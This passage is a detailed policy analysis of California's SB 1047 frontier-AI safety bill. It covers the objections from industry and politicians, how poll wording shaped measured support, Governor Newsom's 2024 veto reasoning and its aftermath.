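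AI companies and their investors fought the bill too. Google published letters against it, according to The American Prospect, a political magazine. Meta, which releases the weights of its Llama models, objected mainly to how the bill would affect open models. Y Combinator, which funds and trains startups, formally lobbied in California for the first time. In its *SB 1047 Letter of Opposition* (2024), the National Venture Capital Association (NVCA), which represents investors in startups, lists imprisonment, fines and a "kill switch" among the bill's penalties. OpenAI declared its opposition on 21 August, in a letter to Wiener from its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon (OpenAI (2024)).

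On 15 August eight Democratic members of Congress from California, including Zoe Lofgren, Anna Eshoo and Ro Khanna, urged Newsom to veto the bill if it reached him. They admitted that commenting on state legislation was "somewhat unusual" for them, Government Technology reported. The next day Nancy Pelosi, the former House Speaker, called the bill "well-intentioned but ill-informed", according to Silicon Republic's *Nancy Pelosi latest to oppose California AI safety bill* (2024). Some speculated that she wanted to weaken Wiener, who might compete with her daughter for Pelosi's seat in Congress. Pelosi denied this in a KQED radio interview.

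The American Prospect calculated that Lofgren, Eshoo and Khanna had together received about $4.2 million over their careers from AI companies, AI investors and software companies whose trade groups opposed the bill. The total includes donations from employees. All three represented parts of Silicon Valley, where many of these donors live and work, so the donations are weak evidence of why they opposed the bill and have no bearing on whether their arguments were sound.

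### Which provisions they attacked

The table sorts the main objections by provision.

| Provision | Objection | Who made it |
|---|---|---|
| Shutdown capability | It would hinder open release, create a target for hackers and make models unreliable to build on | CalChamber, Andreessen Horowitz, Lofgren |
| Court orders to shut down or delete a model | They were too harsh, and customers could suddenly lose a model | CalChamber, Andreessen Horowitz |
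| Regulator | Its mandate was unclear, it had too much discretion, and the work belonged to federal agencies | CalChamber, Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI |
| Penalties and perjury | They were out of proportion and would frighten developers | CalChamber, NVCA, Andreessen Horowitz |
| Liability for other people's misuse | Developers could not foresee or prevent it | CalChamber, Lofgren |
| Thresholds | They would soon cover startups | Andreessen Horowitz |

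The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz made the most detailed case against the shutdown requirement. In its letter of 2 August, it argued that hackers could exploit a kill switch much as they exploit a backdoor in encryption. It also argued that every developer would need a switch, because developers could not practically know before training whether the bill would cover a model.

The comparison with encryption is misleading. A backdoor in encryption exposes people's private data, while a hacker who took over a hosted model's off switch could take the model offline. That would be a serious disruption, but any company that runs an online service already faces this risk. The claim that developers could not predict whether the bill would cover their models is also weak, because developers do not spend $100 million on computing power by accident. A company planning a $95 million training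 run might have prepared a shutdown capability in case it went over budget, but most developers would have known they were far below the threshold.

Andreessen Horowitz made a better point about the state's power to halt a model. It warned that startups building on a covered model might lose access overnight if the attorney general ordered the developer to shut it down. Only a judge could have given that order, but it would have harmed innocent customers just as much. NVCA's complaint about a "kill switch" confused this power with the developer's own ability to shut a model down, though the complaint had some basis because early drafts let a court order a full shutdown.

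Liability and penalties drew more criticism than shutdown did. Only one of Andreessen Horowitz's seven numbered objections was about the kill switch, while two were about criminal and civil liability. Critics discussed shutdown even less after legislators agreed in mid-August to narrow the bill. Neither OpenAI's letter nor the one that Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) sent to the Speaker of the Assembly on 19 August mentioned shutdown. Both letters argued mainly that the federal government should handle the problem, and Lofgren and Eshoo added that the science was too immature to support the law.

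Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). This was nearly right, since OpenAI mentioned the safety protocols, the attorney general's role and the Board of Frontier Models only to argue that federal agencies should do this work.

### Regulating uses instead of models

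CalChamber complained that the bill regulated AI technology "as opposed to its high-risk applications". The same model can help a student with chemistry homework or help a terrorist make a chemical weapon, so opponents argued that the danger comes from the person who uses the model and that this person should be liable. Andreessen Horowitz added that federal law already makes it a crime to create weapons of mass destruction or carry out large cyberattacks. Opponents concluded that duties on developers would cost a lot and do little to protect people.

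The argument works well for most uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, where the employer knows far more than the developer about what could go wrong. But it works badly when a model causes harm on its own, a case SB 1047 explicitly covered, because there may be no user who intended the harm.

A criminal's guilt also doesn't rule out duties for others. The threat of prison may not deter someone planning mass murder, or hackers employed by a hostile government, but the developer can test a model and add safeguards before such people can use it. Banks have to watch for money laundering for a similar reason, even though laundering is already a crime.

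Lofgren and Eshoo proposed controlling the physical tools that people need to make weapons. This could work well against biological weapons, since companies that make DNA to order can check what their customers are buying. It would not stop a cyberattack on the power grid, because that requires no laboratory. California could also have regulated both the physical tools and the AI models.

Some opponents doubted that there was a danger to regulate. NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), which the technology trade group signed with seven other organizations, called the harms "entirely theoretical" because nobody had used a large general-purpose model to cause mass casualties. That was true, but the bill was meant to prevent the first such case. The letter also cited a study concluding that large language models cannot acquire new skills independently and therefore pose no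 existential threat. Even if the study was right, people could still misuse a model to do harm without the model learning anything by itself.

In his reply to Lofgren, Wiener argued that the risks were tangible. He cited Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who expected advanced models to be able to create new pathogens soon. Lofgren had also objected that the bill neglected present harms such as discrimination and deepfakes. Wiener answered that California usually deals with one problem per bill, and that legislators had begun the session with more than 50 bills on AI. He listed nine, several of which regulated particular uses. He added that some of the companies fighting SB 1047 also opposed some or all of those bills. Their opposition is a reason to doubt how much they wanted use-based rules, but it does not refute their argument for such rules.

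### Leaving AI safety to the federal government

OpenAI argued that regulation should be federal. It said that chemical, biological and nuclear weapons are matters of national security, that federal agencies have the relevant expertise, and that if states competed with them for scarce specialists, both would be weaker. It also said that different rules in different states would slow companies down, while a single federal framework would help the United States stay ahead of China. Lofgren and Eshoo added that only the federal government could negotiate with other countries. They pointed out that they had defended California's privacy and clean-air laws against federal interference, but thought the national interest was greater here.

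The points about expertise and diplomacy were sound. A state attorney general, for example, has no access to classified intelligence about weapons programmes. But these points show only that a good federal law would be better than a good state law. They were a reason to reject SB 1047 only if a federal law was coming soon, or if having no law was better than having a state one.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024) says the bill would "duplicate the federal efforts". The federal measures OpenAI listed included voluntary commitments by AI companies, an executive order by President Biden, and three bills in Congress to support the US AI Safety Institute, computing resources for researchers, and AI education. None of them contained the bill's requirement that a company be able to shut down its model. Congress did not pass any of the three bills before its session ended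 in January 2025, and President Trump revoked the executive order that month.

Wiener had predicted the first of these failures. He wrote that, apart from banning TikTok, Congress had not passed major technology legislation "since computers used floppy disks", and that California had acted on data privacy and net neutrality while Congress did nothing. Sunny Gandhi, replying for Encode Justice in *Setting the Record Straight*, found it surprising that members of a gridlocked Congress wanted to obstruct progress in a state.

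Andreessen Horowitz went further and argued that the bill was unconstitutional. Under a doctrine called the dormant Commerce Clause, courts can strike down a state law if it burdens trade between states far more than it benefits the state. The firm said that the burdens were tremendous and the benefits to California "essentially nil". It cited opinions from National Pork Producers Council v. Ross (2023), in which most of the Supreme Court's justices accepted that this test still exists. But the Court ruled for California in that case and let it ban the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, even though farmers in other states raised nearly all of them.

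The firm also said that the text did not limit the bill to companies doing business in California, which was a real gap in the drafting. It claimed too that developers could escape the bill by moving to another state. That claim is hard to reconcile with its constitutional argument, since a law that companies can avoid so easily would not burden interstate trade much.

### Penalties, prison and leaving California

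Many opponents argued that the bill's duties were vague and its penalties severe, so cautious companies would leave California.

Some of the bill's duties were vague, such as the July draft's requirement of "reasonable assurance" of safety. Lofgren objected that the standards and tests needed to judge safety did not exist yet. Wiener replied that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, had just published a detailed draft, and that anyone who waited for complete clarity would never legislate. Lofgren also wrote that the bill required companies to "adhere" to guidance from NIST and the industry, but it only required them to consider it.

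Legislators fixed some of the bill's vagueness. In April CalChamber complained that developers would have to report "unsafe" behaviour by a model without knowing what that meant. By June the bill counted an incident only if it demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. In August legislators also adopted a "reasonable care" standard, which was more familiar because courts have long used it in negligence cases.

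Until August, the bill required a senior officer of each developer to certify compliance under penalty of perjury, which created a real but remote risk of prison. Honest mistakes and failure to build a safe model are not perjury. But the certificate had to estimate how much harm a model might cause, and Andreessen Horowitz worried that an officer could be prosecuted for leaving out some unlikely disaster. California law gives this worry a little support, because if a person makes an unqualified statement without knowing it to be true, the law treats it as a knowing falsehood. An officer could have avoided the problem by explaining how uncertain the estimate was.

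The firm also predicted that lawyers would have companies list every imaginable risk, making the certificates less useful. That seems likely, and it was a good reason to remove the perjury penalty from the bill.

The prediction of an exodus was much weaker. If the duties applied to any company doing business in California, as Wiener had told legislators, a developer that moved to Texas would still have had to comply unless it also gave up its customers in what was then the world's fifth-largest economy. Andreessen Horowitz pointed out that Tesla had moved its headquarters to Texas and that San Francisco and San Jose had recently lost technology jobs. These examples may show that California is an expensive or difficult place to run a business, but not that a company would leave because of a law that would still apply to it.

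The bill's opponents had better evidence from Europe. Both Lofgren and Andreessen Horowitz noted that Meta had decided not to release an advanced model there because of European regulation, and the firm added that Apple was holding back AI features. Large companies do sometimes keep products out of a rich market, but neither company left Europe. Apple's dispute was also about a competition law, and it brought its main AI features to European iPhones in spring 2025.

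The American Prospect asked researchers at leading AI companies whether their employers would change their behaviour to avoid the bill, and one called the idea "complete nonsense". The researchers spoke anonymously and may not have known their companies' plans, but the companies had a reason to exaggerate the threat while legislators were still voting.

### Costs for startups and the largest firms

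Opponents also argued that a safety law would protect the companies it was meant to restrain, because smaller developers would fall behind. Writing a protocol, hiring an auditor and paying lawyers cost roughly the same for a small developer as for a large one. If compliance cost $2 million a year, it would equal 2 percent of the price of a $100 million training run but only 0.2 percent of a $1 billion run. Lofgren and Eshoo feared that the few companies covered by the bill would also influence how officials applied it.

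Fixed compliance costs do weigh more heavily on smaller companies, but even the smallest company that had to comply would have been able to spend $100 million on the computing power for one model. The bill's opponents had to show that it covered ordinary startups to establish that it threatened them.

Andreessen Horowitz tried to do this in several ways:

- It said that many AI startups had raised more than $100 million to pay for training. But the threshold counted only the computing power used to train one model, and no startup can spend all its money on that.
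- It said that the bill covered fine-tuning regardless of cost. This was true in July, but fine-tuning on the scale that the draft covered would still have cost tens of millions of dollars.
- It said that at least three existing models already exceeded 3×10^25 operations. That was the threshold for fine-tuning a covered model; the one for new models was more than three times as high.
- It said that anyone who modified a covered model in any way would be subject to the law. The duties applied only to developers, and a startup that modified a model lightly was not one.
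- It said that progress in computing would soon bring many startups under the bill, just as ordinary smartphones now exceed old export limits on supercomputers. But the export limits had no minimum price. Because SB 1047 did, cheaper computing would have taken models out of its scope.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection was right that the bill would not create "exorbitant costs for startups", at least in the usual sense of the word "startup". The bill would, however, have covered a few very well-funded young companies, such as Elon Musk's xAI, if their training runs were large enough.

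The early June draft spared companies that built on an existing model most of the duties it imposed on companies that trained a rival model from scratch. The Chamber of Progress argued that this would encourage companies to depend on the largest developers instead of competing with them. The draft did create that incentive, but it mattered only to companies rich enough to train a covered model, and compliance would have been a small part of the cost of doing so.

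In the joint veto letter, reproduced in R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047*, the coalition complained that legislators had reduced CalCompute, a computing cluster meant to help smaller organizations, to a feasibility study that might lead to nothing. This criticism of the final bill was fair, but it supports funding the cluster rather than dropping the safety duties.

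The largest companies also did not seem to expect the bill to help them. Google, Meta and OpenAI all opposed it. They may have had other reasons, but companies rarely fight a law that they expect to protect them from competition. Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator claimed to speak for small companies, but The American Prospect pointed out that both had invested in OpenAI. Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, sat on Meta's board.

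### The bill's supporters

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on neural networks, supported the bill in an August letter with the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the law professor Lawrence Lessig. They called it "remarkably light-touch" for the scale of the risks, as TIME reported, and noted that developers would not need a licence or official permission to train a model.

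Supporters often defended the bill by emphasizing how little power it gave the state, and Wiener objected to the nickname "kill switch". Supporters mostly campaigned for safety testing, which opponents found harder to attack than a power to halt AI.

More than 120 current and former employees of leading AI companies also supported the bill, according to *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), a press release by the bill's sponsors, Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action. These employees knew more than most people about what their companies were building, and supporting a bill that an employer opposed could damage a career. But they were a small share of the industry's staff and had chosen to speak out, so their support does not show what most of their colleagues thought.

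Supporters listed by the sponsors also included more than 70 academics, more than 180 artists, the National Organization for Women, and unions such as SEIU (service workers) and SAG-AFTRA (actors). A few startups that develop or use AI, such as Imbue, Magic and Notion, supported the bill too, disagreeing with the investors who claimed to speak for young companies.

Elon Musk came out in favour of the bill on 26 August, two days before the Assembly vote. KQED reported that he called it "a tough call". He supported the bill even though his company xAI was training very large models and would probably have had to comply. xAI competed with OpenAI, but a law that applied to both would not have given xAI a clear advantage.

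### How the question changed the polls

The sponsors' press release counted "77% of California voters" as part of the bill's coalition. That number came from a poll that one of the sponsors paid for. A business group's poll found 28 percent support.

| Pollster and sponsor | Dates in 2024 | Sample | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Binder Research, for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund | 18–22 May | 800 likely California voters | 77% | Not given |
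| Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI) | 9 July | 1,000 Californians | 59% | 20% |
| AIPI | 4–5 August | 1,000 California voters | 65% | 25% |
| Bold Decision, for the California Chamber of Commerce | 9–12 August | 1,005 likely California voters | 28% | 46% |
| YouGov, for Economic Security Project Action | 11–13 September | 1,136 registered voters nationwide | 78% | 12% |
| AIPI, with Dean Ball | 13–14 September | 1,018 likely California voters | 62% | 25% |
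| University of Southern California and two state universities | 12–25 September | 1,685 likely California voters | 57% | 15% |

The two highest results came from nearly identical questions. Both David Binder Research's *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024) and YouGov's *Registered Voter Omnibus* (2024) told people that companies would have to test powerful AI systems and add "reasonable safeguards" if the tests showed that a system could shut down the power grid or create biological weapons. Safeguards described this way are hard to oppose, and neither question included an argument against the bill or mentioned what it might cost.

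YouGov also asked whether Newsom should sign the bill or reject it, and 80 percent said he should sign. That question did not offer a "not sure" option, which 10 percent had chosen when YouGov asked whether they supported the bill.

The Chamber of Commerce's poll was slanted much more heavily the other way. Respondents first read that AI could create up to 11 million jobs in California within five years (Rosenblatt 2024, *California Statewide Survey regarding AI*), though the state had only about 18 million jobs in total. In the next question, they read that SB 1047 would create an agency "to determine how AI models can be developed", that small startups might pay tens of millions of dollars in fines if they did not "implement orders from state bureaucrats", and that such rules might drive companies away. The question included no argument in favour of the bill.

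Much of this description was false. The proposed regulator had no power to give companies orders. Penalties could have reached tens of millions of dollars, but only for companies that had spent around $100 million or more on computing power for a model. The Chamber told The American Prospect that the question came directly from the bill's language. Even after reading the description, more than half of respondents did not oppose the bill.

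AIPI campaigns for AI regulation, but its questions were more balanced. The main question in AIPI's *SB 1047 Survey* (2024) included the opponents' claims that the bill's supporters were "fear mongering" and that it would create red tape, drive companies away and hurt small and open-source developers. Support was 18 points lower than in the Binder poll. The counterarguments probably explain much of the gap, but perhaps not all of it, because the polls also differed in other ways.

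Critics still distrusted AIPI, so it wrote the questions for its September poll with Dean Ball, a researcher sceptical of regulating AI. The question described audits, a new state board and lawsuits by the attorney general, and then gave each side's main arguments. According to AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*, 62 percent supported the bill. When people read the names of prominent supporters and opponents, the supporters' lead narrowed to 48 percent against 33 percent. USC's *State poll* (2024) reports 57 percent support in the universities' poll, which had no sponsor with a stake in the bill.

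Support among Californians who heard both sides was therefore probably around 60 percent, but few people held strong views. In AIPI's July poll, 38 percent were unsure how their representatives should vote on the bill, and 47 percent said a legislator's support for it would not affect their own vote.

Wording also affected poll answers about federal regulation. In its poll, the Chamber asked where AI policy was "best addressed", and 51 percent chose the federal level and 25 percent chose the states. AIPI and Ball asked what California should do if Congress remained inactive, and 47 percent wanted the state to lead and 34 percent wanted only federal rules. These results are compatible, because someone can prefer a federal law and still want a state law if Congress does not pass one, as Wiener did.

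### What the polls asked about shutdown

In its July poll, AIPI asked whether models should have "emergency shutdown capabilities" that let developers disable the copies they held. Support was 73 percent, with 6 percent opposed and the rest unsure. Only one of the poll's eight provisions, a general requirement for safety measures, met less opposition.

In August, AIPI's *Poll* found 82 percent support for the same shutdown capability. Support for safety measures, cybersecurity and liability also rose by nine or ten points, so the increase probably does not mean that shutdown had become more popular.

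The question was easy to agree with because it described an emergency, included no argument against the requirement, and left the developer in control of the shutdown. It therefore measured support for a shutdown capability, not for halt power. None of these polls included a question about whether a judge or an official should be able to order a company to stop a model.

In the July poll, 53 percent supported creating the proposed regulator, the Frontier Model Division, 20 points fewer than supported the shutdown capability. Most of the difference came from people who were unsure. The gap was 11 points among Democrats but much wider among Republicans, 70 percent of whom supported the shutdown capability and 36 percent the division. Many Republicans apparently wanted AI models to have an off switch but did not want a new state office to oversee AI companies.

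The August poll came closer to measuring support for the power to order a halt. In it, 69 percent of respondents wanted the bill to enforce safety standards before any harm occurred, while 17 percent preferred to hold companies liable only after a catastrophe. But enforcement can mean a fine or an order to stop, and the poll did not distinguish between the two.

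## The governor's reasons for the veto

Newsom sent SB 1047 back to the Senate unsigned on 29 September 2024, a day before his deadline. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, conceded much of the supporters' case. He agreed that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and that it might have to regulate alone if Congress did nothing. He objected to how the bill chose what to regulate. His argument had five premises:

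1. The bill selected models by their cost and the computing power used to train them, not by the risks they posed.
2. Smaller, specialized models might prove as dangerous as the ones it covered, or more so.
3. The bill could therefore give the public a "false sense of security".
4. It ignored whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, and it applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system.
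5. Rules should follow empirical evidence, including an analysis of where AI's abilities are heading, and keep pace with the technology.

### Cost and computing power

The bill used both thresholds and an evaluation of a system's "actual risks", though Newsom presented them as alternatives. The thresholds decided which developers had to test their models. After that, whether a developer could release a model depended on its risk, so a company could have sold a $200 million model that posed no unreasonable risk of critical harm. The state needs some rule of this kind because nobody knows a model's risks before testing it, and testing every student's project would be wasteful.

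Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) accept in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that cost and computing power can be poor measures of danger, but argue that these may be the only workable ones until government agencies can evaluate models well themselves. They add that setting a threshold too low does little harm when it only triggers paperwork.

Newsom had a stronger argument when he asked for rules that could adapt. Supporters could point out that the operation threshold would be reset every year from 2027, and that the Legislature told the Government Operations Agency to consider how much computing power had gone into models already identified as dangerous. But the agency could not lower the cost threshold, so better training methods could take models out of the bill's scope, just as cheaper computing could. Suppose a model with some dangerous ability costs $200 million to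 train in 2025, and by 2027 better methods need only a quarter of the computing power. The next company to build such a model would spend $50 million, which is below the cost threshold, so the bill would not cover it.

Something like this soon happened, though not necessarily with a dangerous ability. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written by an expert group that Newsom appointed, cites the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 as evidence that a given level of performance now took less computing power. The report still calls thresholds "often imperfect but necessary".

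### Smaller models and false security

Newsom gave no example of a small but dangerous model. One plausible example is a model trained only on biological data, which can cost far less to train than a general chatbot and might help someone design a virus. Another is a distilled model, which a developer makes by training a small model on the outputs of a large one. The researcher Ashwinee Panda, quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, called Newsom's focus on size "remarkably prescient" because of distillation. The bill would have missed most distilled models because they are not copies of the large models and so would not have counted as derivatives.

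The bill's failure to regulate small models was as good a reason to widen it as to reject it. The veto left those models as unregulated as the bill would have, and it left large ones unregulated too. SB 1047 expressly left other legal duties in place, so legislators could have passed a second law for specialized models. The bill also barred companies that developed covered models from punishing employees for warning the state about a dangerous model, even one below the bill's thresholds.

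Newsom's argument therefore depended on his third premise, that partial protection could be worse than none. This can be true, since a driver who trusts a car's automatic braking too much may pay less attention to the road. For it to be true of SB 1047, the public or legislators would have to feel reassured by the bill and neglect smaller models as a result. Newsom offered no evidence that they would, and audits and incident reports from the largest developers might just as easily have drawn attention to the rest of the industry. He also did not apply this reasoning to the other AI bills he signed that month, most of which dealt with a single narrow danger.

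The bill left out small models for a good reason, to spare startups and universities the cost of complying. After the veto, Nancy Pelosi thanked Newsom for helping "small entrepreneurs and academia", rather than big technology companies, to dominate AI. Yet a bill that addressed Newsom's complaint about the exclusion of small models would have put new duties on those same groups.

### High-risk settings

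SB 1047 would have covered only large models, but for many harms the setting matters more than the model's size. A small model that decides which hospital patients to treat first can do more damage through ordinary mistakes than a large one that suggests recipes.

But the bill dealt with catastrophes, and the setting where a model is deployed is a poor guide to whether it could cause one. The same model that suggests recipes to one person may give another precise instructions for attacking a power grid. Opponents who wanted to regulate uses instead of models faced the same problem.

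Newsom's complaint about "the most basic functions" also misdescribed the bill. Its duties fell mainly on the developer, so a restaurant that used a covered model to take bookings would have had none. Mowshowitz argued that regulating by use would burden basic functions far more, because every business would have to check its use of AI against a growing list of rules. Dean Ball, the researcher sceptical of AI regulation who had worked on one of the polls, shared that fear and pointed out that companies seeking state contracts already had to document all their uses of generative AI because of an executive order by Newsom.

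The shutdown duty did take some account of the setting, through its clause on critical infrastructure.

JURIST's *California governor vetoes AI regulation bill for over-breadth* (2024) reported that Newsom found the bill both "insufficiently broad" and "overly sweeping". Wiener complained in his office's *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill* that, in Newsom's account, the bill "doesn't go far enough, yet goes too far". The two objections are compatible, since a law can miss dangerous small models and also burden harmless uses of large ones. But Newsom did not describe a rule that would avoid both faults.

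### Empirical evidence

Newsom wrote that the bill was "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems. Wiener replied that some of the leading minds in AI had crafted it, and that any suggestion it lacked an empirical basis was "patently absurd". His reply appealed to the experts' authority without identifying the evidence they had relied on.

Casper and colleagues have a better response to thin evidence about AI's risks, which is for the state to make companies produce more of it. They distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how they do it. They argue that weak evidence may justify delaying a ban on a product, but is a reason to adopt rules about testing, records and reports quickly. SB 1047 contained versions of more than half of the 15 evidence-producing measures they recommend,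 including independent risk assessments, incident reports and documented shutdown procedures.

This defence applies to only part of the bill. The ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk was a substantive restriction, as was a court order to stop running one. The duty to build a shutdown capability was closer to process regulation, because it specified how developers should prepare and did not keep any product off the market.

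Casper and colleagues also warn that a clean record can be misleading, as it was for the space shuttle Challenger, which had flown nine successful missions before the 1986 disaster. They group Newsom with politicians who dismissed risks that nobody had yet observed. This is only partly fair, because Newsom refused to wait for a catastrophe, and an analysis of AI's trajectory is itself a kind of forecast. His expert group later took the same broad view of evidence, noting that people can predict the harm from a nuclear weapon without seeing one explode.

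Newsom did not explain which provisions such an analysis would have changed. It might have led to different thresholds, though the bill already let an agency revise some of them. It seems less likely to have shown that a developer should not be able to switch off its own model.

### What Newsom did not mention

Newsom mentioned the Board of Frontier Models once, in his opening description of the bill, and did not object to the board. He did not mention the shutdown duty, the attorney general, injunctions, penalties, audits or open-weight models. His closest reference to any of these was the phrase "certain safeguards and policies", which developers and computing providers would have had to adopt.

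This silence does not mean he approved of those provisions. Under California's constitution, the governor returns a vetoed bill with any objections, but the list need not be complete, and one objection is enough. If Newsom thought the thresholds covered the wrong models, he did not need to discuss each duty that depended on them. The August amendments had also removed the Frontier Model Division and the explicit references to shutdown orders, and the bill's critics had largely stopped talking about shutdown by then.

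For the same reasons, the message is not evidence that Newsom rejected halt powers. An opponent of a later shutdown requirement could fairly cite it against cost-based thresholds, but not against the requirement itself.

Newsom wrote that "severe consequences for bad actors must be clear and enforceable", and he did not object to the attorney general or the courts enforcing them. But he may have meant "bad actors" to refer to criminals who misuse AI, not the companies that develop it. "Consequences" also suggests punishment after the event more than an order to stop. He accepted some rules before harm occurs, since he called for "proactive guardrails", but that term could cover anything from a published safety plan to a shutdown order.

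Newsom did sign AB 2655, which requires large online platforms to remove certain deceptive election content and provides for injunctions, according to the Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (2024). This is a little evidence that he had no general objection to injunctions in AI laws. But an order to take down a fake video is a much smaller matter than an order to switch off a model that millions of people use.

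### Newsom's remarks in September

Newsom had discussed the bill on 17 September at Dreamforce, a San Francisco conference run by the software company Salesforce. On stage with Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, he worried about the bill's "chilling effect, particularly in the open source community", as quoted in TechCrunch's *Governor Newsom on California AI bill SB 1047* (2024). He said he couldn't "solve for everything" and had to weigh demonstrable risks against hypothetical ones.

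Bloomberg's *Newsom Says He’s Concerned About ‘Chilling Effect’ of AI Bill* (2024) also quotes him on California's lead in AI: "We dominate this space, and I don't want to lose that." He described some of the other AI bills on his desk as "more surgical", and on stage he signed several bills against election misinformation. According to TechCrunch, he suggested that people had probably overstated how much SB 1047 would disrupt the industry overnight. He was more concerned about the effect of signing the wrong bills over several years.

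In an interview at the conference, Newsom said he had listened backstage as two leaders in the field argued over whether he should sign the bill. He said the decision on such a divisive bill depended on "who the last person on the call was" and how persuasive they were, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024).

At Dreamforce, Newsom worried mainly that the bill would affect the industry too much. In his veto message twelve days later, his first objection was that the bill covered too few models. He mentioned innovation only briefly and did not mention open source.

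Bettors on the site Polymarket took the Dreamforce remarks as a sign of a veto, and the bill's chances there fell from 46 to 20 percent that day. Mowshowitz noted that the share prices of AI companies barely moved, either then or on the first trading day after the veto, and concluded that the bill could not have been a serious threat to the industry. However, if the law would have cut the value of the chipmaker Nvidia by 5 percent, a 26-point drop in the bill's chances should have raised the share price by only about 1.3 percent (0.26 × 5), which is an ordinary day's movement for that stock. The small price changes are therefore good evidence against a catastrophe for the industry, but not against a moderate cost.

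### Explanations of his motives

Many of the bill's supporters did not believe the reasons Newsom gave. Mowshowitz argued that Newsom would have been even less likely to sign a broader bill. The journalist Kelsey Piper doubted that anyone in California thought the bill's narrowness was the real reason.

How Newsom's office handled the bill lends some support to these doubts. Wiener said the governor's office had not engaged with his as the bill moved through the legislature, according to KQED's *California Blinks*. Governors often stay out of debates over pending bills, but Newsom did not always do so. When he vetoed a bill on driverless trucks the same weekend, he said he had offered amendments that were not accepted. If the bill's omission of small models was decisive, his office had months to ask Wiener to include them.

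Observers have offered several other explanations, all of them interpretations.

**Industry pressure.** Transformer's opinion piece *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires* pointed to Andreessen Horowitz, which had hired a Newsom confidant as a lobbyist, and to the investor Ron Conway, a major Democratic donor who reportedly lobbied hard against the bill. The Los Angeles Times reported that Conway was also one of more than half a dozen technology executives and investors who each gave over $100,000 to Newsom's campaign against a recall attempt. Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action, one of the bill's sponsors, blamed the influence of the "deep pocketed tech industry".

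These connections show that the industry had access to Newsom, but they don't establish that it changed his mind. That year he had signed a bill restricting addictive social media feeds for children, over the opposition of two technology trade groups. Dee Dee Myers, who directed the governor's office of business development, said that Newsom wanted "smart regulations" that balanced different interests. In the first half of 2024, Facebook and Google spent nearly $800,000 lobbying California officials on SB 1047 and dozens of other policies.

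Friedland (2024), writing for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, reported that observers saw lobbying and the opposition of prominent members of California's congressional delegation as key factors in the veto. Pelosi and eight other Democrats had publicly opposed the bill. Their opposition made a veto easier for Newsom to defend politically, but their public statements do not show how much it influenced him.

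**National ambitions.** Transformer also claimed that Newsom wanted to run for president and could not risk alienating wealthy donors. KQED reported similar speculation but noted that his ambitions were presumably on hold because Kamala Harris was then the Democratic candidate. Ambition could also have been a reason to sign, since most polls found more Californians for the bill than against it. But few Californians held strong views, while donors and companies on the losing side would probably have remembered his decision.

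Thad Kousser, a political scientist at the University of California, San Diego, gave KQED a less cynical explanation. He said few people in Sacramento could predict how the bill would affect the industry, and that Newsom and his advisers, faced with so many warnings, may have decided a veto was safer.

Newsom's remarks in September are a better guide to his reasons than any of these theories, because he made them before he had a decision to defend. They suggest that he was worried about California's lead in AI and thought the risks were less certain than the bill's supporters did. It is unclear from the remarks whether he reached that view himself or lobbyists and party leaders persuaded him.

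### What followed the veto

Google and OpenAI welcomed the veto, according to Campus Technology's *California Governor Vetoes AI Regulation Bill, Calls for More Targeted Approach* (2024). Calvin, of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, called the veto "an unnecessary and dangerous gamble with the public’s safety". Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, described the bill as imperfect but "a promising first step", and said his company would seek a consensus the following year.

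On the day of the veto, Newsom asked Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace to help the state develop workable safeguards. Their work was to include the trajectory analysis that Newsom had found missing from the bill. Li was a controversial choice because she had recently founded an AI startup, World Labs, and had argued that SB 1047's "kill switch" would "devastate the open-source community". However, the shutdown duty in the final text did not apply to copies that other people had downloaded. Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, which drew on the group's recommendations, according to the Office of the Governor of California (2025).

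Newsom also signed SB 896, which requires the state's Office of Emergency Services to analyze the threats that generative AI poses to critical infrastructure, including those that could lead to mass casualties. The office was already studying energy systems with AI companies, and he told it to examine water systems next and then communications. This work could help the state prepare for an emergency, but SB 896, as his office summarized it, did not give anyone the power to halt a model.

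The governor's office said that he had signed 17 bills on generative AI in 30 days, but its own list has 18, and MultiState's *California’s Newsom Signs 18 AI Bills But Vetoes SB 1047* gives the same number. Many deal with particular uses, such as sexual deepfakes, political advertisements and health insurers' decisions about treatment. But AB 2013 requires AI developers to publish information about their training data, regardless of how people use the models. Newsom was therefore willing to regulate developers directly, at least by requiring disclosure. None of the 18 bills, as the office summarized them, required a developer to be able to shut down a model.

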